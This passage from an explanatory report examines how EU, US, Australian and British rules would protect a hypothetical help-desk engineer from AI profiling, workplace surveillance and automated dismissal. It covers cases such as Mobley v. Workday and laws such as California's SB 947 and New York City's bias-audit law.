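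A practical example supports the option on early consultation. BT Group, the British telecommunications company, involved its mobile repair workers and others in designing software to allocate the repair workers' jobs. Adams-Prassl reports that the company got the savings it wanted and that workers kept a say in their schedules. This is only one case, so it shows that early involvement can work but not how often it does. The OECD's experiment in German factories also suggests that early involvement can work, though it used a simulation.

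Yearly assessments would catch problems that develop after a system starts running. Employers could remove confidential details from the public version, but representatives and regulators would see the full assessment.

### Three proposals and Joan's profile

Parliament's proposed ban on certain data would give Joan the clearest protection against surveillance. The profiler couldn't store what she tells colleagues about her migraines, infer her mood or estimate whether she might join a union. The ban wouldn't stop her employer from counting her tickets or setting an impossible target.

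It could even make her profile less accurate. If "private communications" were defined broadly, the software couldn't read Tom's thanks in the team chat, which may be the only written evidence of her help. A narrow definition would let it read the chat, including the mention of migraines, because a model has to process a message before it can classify it as private. An employer could avoid part of this problem by excluding direct messages and letting people submit evidence of help they gave.

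Requiring a human to decide on dismissals would protect Joan from software that locks workers out automatically, as Uber's did to drivers, according to the Dutch regulator. It would protect her much less if her level of 2.0 put her on a shortlist and her manager didn't know about the phone calls. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 workers, a manager who caught half of the 95 false flags would still leave about 47 good workers on the list, alongside at most 45 who were underperforming.

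The requirement would also come late. Parliament would let software allocate tasks, so Joan could lose the difficult database tickets, and with them the chance to show her skill, long before a manager considered dismissing her. Her right to an explanation of how the software allocates tasks could help if she noticed the change and asked.

Of the three, only consultation before deployment could fix the profile itself. A representative who had worked on the support desk might ask how the software treats help given by phone, and the company could add a way to record that help. The talks could also cover targets, access to chats and the use of profiles in dismissals. But Parliament's version would not require the employer to accept any of these changes, and Joan would get no consultation if her company were too small or had no representatives.

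Representatives can also overlook an engineer who spends much of her time helping others, because most of her colleagues may do little of this and be happy with a profile based on tickets. An employer could look for such cases by first running the profiler on a small group of volunteers, comparing the results with what their colleagues know about their work, and showing the representatives the differences before the talks begin.

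## What limits apply in the United States and elsewhere?

If Joan worked in Ohio, her employer could probably start profiling her without telling her, and dismiss her based on an incorrect database level. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for a bad reason, or for no reason, unless a law forbids that reason.

The United States has no general federal law on AI at work. Workers rely on older laws about discrimination, union organising and consumer reports, and on newer state rules. The labour advocate Sara Steffens told a House subcommittee in 2026 that no federal law requires employers to tell staff about monitoring, although New York, Connecticut and Delaware do (*Testimony of Sara Steffens*).

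### Discrimination and the Workday case

US federal law bans employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion, disability or age (for workers 40 and over), among other characteristics. The ban covers promotion, pay and dismissal as well as hiring, and applies whether a manager or software makes the decision.

A worker can challenge a neutral-looking rule by showing that it puts her group at a disadvantage, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and the employer must then show that the job requires the rule. Suppose a company considers 100 men and 100 women for promotion, and its profiler recommends 40 of the men and 26 of the women. The women's rate is 65% of the men's, and US federal agencies have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. A worker would struggle to make this argument alone, because she can't see anyone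 else's scores.

A worker who claims discrimination would get less help from the federal government than before. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact. The commission's guidance on AI has been deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves.

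The most important case so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), describes four more plaintiffs who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected. Other applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

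On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' newer claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in one of these, the plaintiffs allege the software uses signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history, to screen people out. Lin also held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

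The case concerns applicants, but the same laws protect current employees. If Workday can be liable as an agent, the maker of a skill profiler might be too. The claim about gaps could matter even more. An engineer who returns from months of cancer treatment to an almost empty profile could argue that the gap is a proxy for her illness.

### Is a score a consumer report?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, written for credit files, might give workers a right to see the scores AI agents give them. It covers companies that compile or evaluate information about people for others to use in decisions such as lending and hiring. An employer that wants such a report needs the worker's written permission and must give her a copy before using it against her. If she disputes something in the report, the company that produced it normally has 30 days to investigate.

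Two job applicants are using this law to sue Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for large employers. They allege that Eightfold labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* also accuses the company of collecting social media profiles, location data and internet activity. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that lets employers analyse information for their own internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

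The law defines employment purposes to include promotion, reassignment and retention, so a win for the applicants could also help current employees. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) adds that the argument is stronger when a tool makes subjective assessments than when it only organises facts such as job titles. By that reasoning, an assessment such as "struggles with database faults" looks more like a consumer report than a list of closed tickets does.

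Joan's protections would still depend largely on who produced the profile. If an outside vendor scored her and sold the result to her employer, she might get a copy of the report before losing her job, and could dispute the three repairs. If her employer built the profile with its own AI agent, she might not have those protections, because no outside company would have supplied a report. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that the law could cover algorithmic scores of current workers, but it withdrew that advice in May 2025.

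### California's rules on dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

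In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, which also covered hiring and promotion. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" and said it failed to address misuse directly, HR Dive reported. Employers would have had to disclose even basic scheduling software, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes “No Robo Bosses Act”*.

The new law requires an employer to notify an employee only after a decision, and only if the employer relied "primarily" on the software. In that case, the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also requires a person to corroborate the software's result. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The notice must say that software was the main basis for the decision, and the employee can ask for a meaningful description of the data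 the software used about her.

The law lets a reviewer corroborate the score with peer reviews or witness interviews, either of which could bring Joan's phone calls to light. But it also accepts the data that produced the score. This is a weakness, because her manager could reread the tickets and conclude in good faith that the software was right.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. Earlier drafts, included in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages. The final law gives them a description instead, and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also drops deactivation from the list of decisions that a human must corroborate, so it may do little for a driver who loses access to an app. The penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can add punitive damages.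 Once the state shows that an employer used software in a decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the software.

Another provision bans employers from using these systems to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights, such as joining a union. An employer that only estimates who might organise, as Whole Foods did for its stores, could argue that the word "and" puts it outside the ban because it hasn't taken any action yet.

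It is also uncertain how the law applies to AI agents. The law covers systems that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". Joan's level of 2.0 is clearly this kind of output. A three-page written assessment that leaves the conclusion to her manager might not be, although it could influence the manager just as much.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, led the opposition to SB 947. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports the Chamber's complaint that the bill had overly broad definitions and undefined standards. The complaint about undefined standards has some force, because the law never defines "primarily". An employer that reads a score before talking to five colleagues can't be sure whether it relied primarily on the score.

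Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes one of them, AB 1883, as banning employers from using AI surveillance to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states. If the statute is as broad as that description, it could cover an agent that reads Joan's messages and reports that she seems unhappy. The European Commission thinks the EU's ban doesn't cover such an agent. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Her employer might argue that AB 1883 doesn't cover such software because it rates how she speaks and doesn't infer what she feels.

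### Access to data in California and Colorado

California's privacy law gives employees of larger businesses the right to see the personal data their employer holds about them, including inferences about their abilities, so Joan could ask for her level before anyone used it against her. Most other states' privacy laws don't cover employees.

The state's privacy agency has added rules on automated decisions, which employers must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as promotion, pay, task allocation or dismissal. The employer must tell workers beforehand, explain the result on request, and let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person who can change the decision. An employer can avoid these duties if a manager understands the output, looks at other information and has the authority to decide differently.

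The agency also requires a risk assessment when a business systematically observes its employees to infer their ability or performance at work, even if a manager makes every decision. Continuous profiling closely fits this description. The business writes the assessment itself, as in the EU.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated systems. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to start by listing every tool that scores, ranks, flags or schedules their workers. An employer can disclose its use of these tools only if it knows where it uses them.

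Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and then replaced it before it took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the original law in court, and a federal judge halted enforcement in April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duties to run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact, as Ogletree Deakins notes.

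Colorado's amended law could still help Joan. It covers software that materially influences major employment decisions, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* lists promotion, pay and performance management among the uses that employers should check. The employer must give notice before using the software and provide information within 30 days of a bad outcome. In some circumstances, it must also offer correction and a meaningful human review.

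If Joan were denied a promotion because of her profile, she would be better off under Colorado's new law than under SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal. But she couldn't sue under the Colorado law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and some employers first get 60 days to fix a violation, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

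### Notices and bias audits

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. The ban covers hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline and dismissal, and forbids using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. Workers can complain to the state's human rights department and later go to court, a route to enforcement that Colorado's law does not offer.

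Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that the tool will be used. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, much as in the example of the 100 men and 100 women. The law sets no passing mark, so a result of 65% wouldn't stop the employer from using the tool.

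Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Many of the other employers may not use a covered tool, since the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

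Enforcement has also been weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations.

Joan would learn little from even a perfect audit, because it doesn't test whether a score is accurate and it leaves out age and disability. If the profiler counted no one's phone calls, and this hurt men and women equally, the audit would find no problem.

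| Rule | In force | Decisions it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's audit law | July 2023 | Hiring and promotion | City agency |
| Illinois's AI law | January 2026 | Hiring to dismissal | State agency, and workers through complaints and lawsuits |
| California's rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Hiring, pay, tasks, promotion and dismissal | Privacy agency and attorney general |
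| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Major employment decisions | Attorney general |
| California's SB 947 | July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

### Warehouse quotas

None of the rules in the table limits how fast people must work. Warehouse quota laws come closer to doing so. California passed the first in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed.

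California law requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota she must meet and of what can happen if she misses it. A quota may not prevent her from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. If she thinks it does, she can ask for 90 days of her own work speed data. An employer that punishes her within 90 days of such a request is presumed to have retaliated unless it can show otherwise.

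These laws apply whether or not the software uses AI, and enforcing them doesn't require proof that the pace of work causes injuries, which Washington's regulator failed to establish in court. But they don't cap the pace. An employer can demand 600 packages an hour if it discloses the number and leaves time for breaks.

Employers also dispute what a quota is. In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas and compares workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to cover this kind of system. Joan's employer might make the same argument if it disciplined everyone in the bottom tenth for tickets closed, but the law covers only warehouses and she works at a help desk.

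### The argument in Congress

Steffens, who has spent nearly 20 years in the labour movement, argued before the House subcommittee that AI lets employers watch every worker on every shift, which used to be too expensive. She said this makes organising more dangerous. Federal law already bans employers from spying on union activity, but an employer that breaks it may only have to post a notice admitting it. The agency that enforces the law had a backlog of more than 15,000 cases.

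Her evidence varies in strength. She cited a study that found Amazon monitored dozens of Facebook groups, most of them private, during a union campaign in Bessemer, Alabama. She also described an Amazon mapping tool that tracks union activity as a current expansion of AI monitoring, but the news report she linked dates from October 2020. Her figure that nearly three-quarters of US employers track their workers comes from a survey published by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software.

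Steffens wants employers to disclose their monitoring tools, and she wants a ban on selling workers' data to brokers. Above all, she wants more workers to have unions, because a shop steward can raise a problem with a new system on the day it appears. Unions have already negotiated contracts that require disclosure and human review, but only about 10% of American workers belong to a union, so unions would help most workers only if organising became much easier.

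California's employers and Newsom, in his veto, argued against new rules on the grounds that broad definitions cover harmless software and produce so many notices that workers miss the few that matter. A worker who receives notices about the shift calendar, the email filter and the expenses form may not read the one about the profiler. This is a good argument for limiting notices to systems that assess people, but a weaker one against telling Joan about such a system.

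Congress has not passed either of the main bills on the subject, which Democratic senators first introduced in 2023. The No Robot Bosses Act would ban employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions and require them to test the systems for bias. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would make employers disclose their monitoring and forbid them from using it against organising. A later bill would extend warehouse quota rules nationwide.

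Steffens also asked Congress to leave states free to pass their own laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The order can't repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress could block one. A vendor that sells in every state might welcome a single set of federal rules, but employees in Illinois would lose protection if those rules were weaker than their state's.

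### Safety law in Australia and data protection in Britain

In late 2025, the government of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, introduced legislation covering software that allocates work. It requires businesses to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the software doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. Businesses must consider whether it creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or unreasonable monitoring. Unions can inspect the software when they suspect a breach.

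This approach, unlike data protection law, makes the legality of a target depend on how it affects people. An impossible ticket quota could be unlawful even if every worker agreed to the monitoring. The approach is much less useful against a wrong score, because Joan's level of 2.0 could keep her from being promoted without making her ill.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney called Australia's rules on workplace monitoring "complicated, confusing and riddled with gaps" in a report covered by Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026). One union told the researchers that some warehouse staff had panic attacks before going into work. The institute proposes a national rule that monitoring must be "fair and reasonable", and wants workers to be able to complain to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal.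 In July 2026 Victoria's government proposed banning the use of biometrics to read workers' emotions.

Britain relies mainly on its own version of the GDPR. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. Employers should choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose, and must inform workers and assess risks much as they would in the EU. The guidance isn't law, but it shows how the regulator interprets the law.

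The regulator used these powers in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. The company could have used identity cards instead, and had not given staff a clear way to refuse. A call-centre worker could similarly argue that her employer doesn't need to analyse her tone of voice to check whether she gave the right answer. But the regulator covers every business in the country and can investigate only a few workplaces.

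The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers make fully automated decisions in more situations than before, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Workers can still ask for an explanation and a human review.

British employees can also challenge an unfair dismissal at a tribunal, a protection that most Americans lack. They qualify after two years in a job, which drops to six months in January 2027. An employer that dismissed Joan for poor performance would have to show that it acted reasonably, and a tribunal could ask why nobody had talked to Tom.
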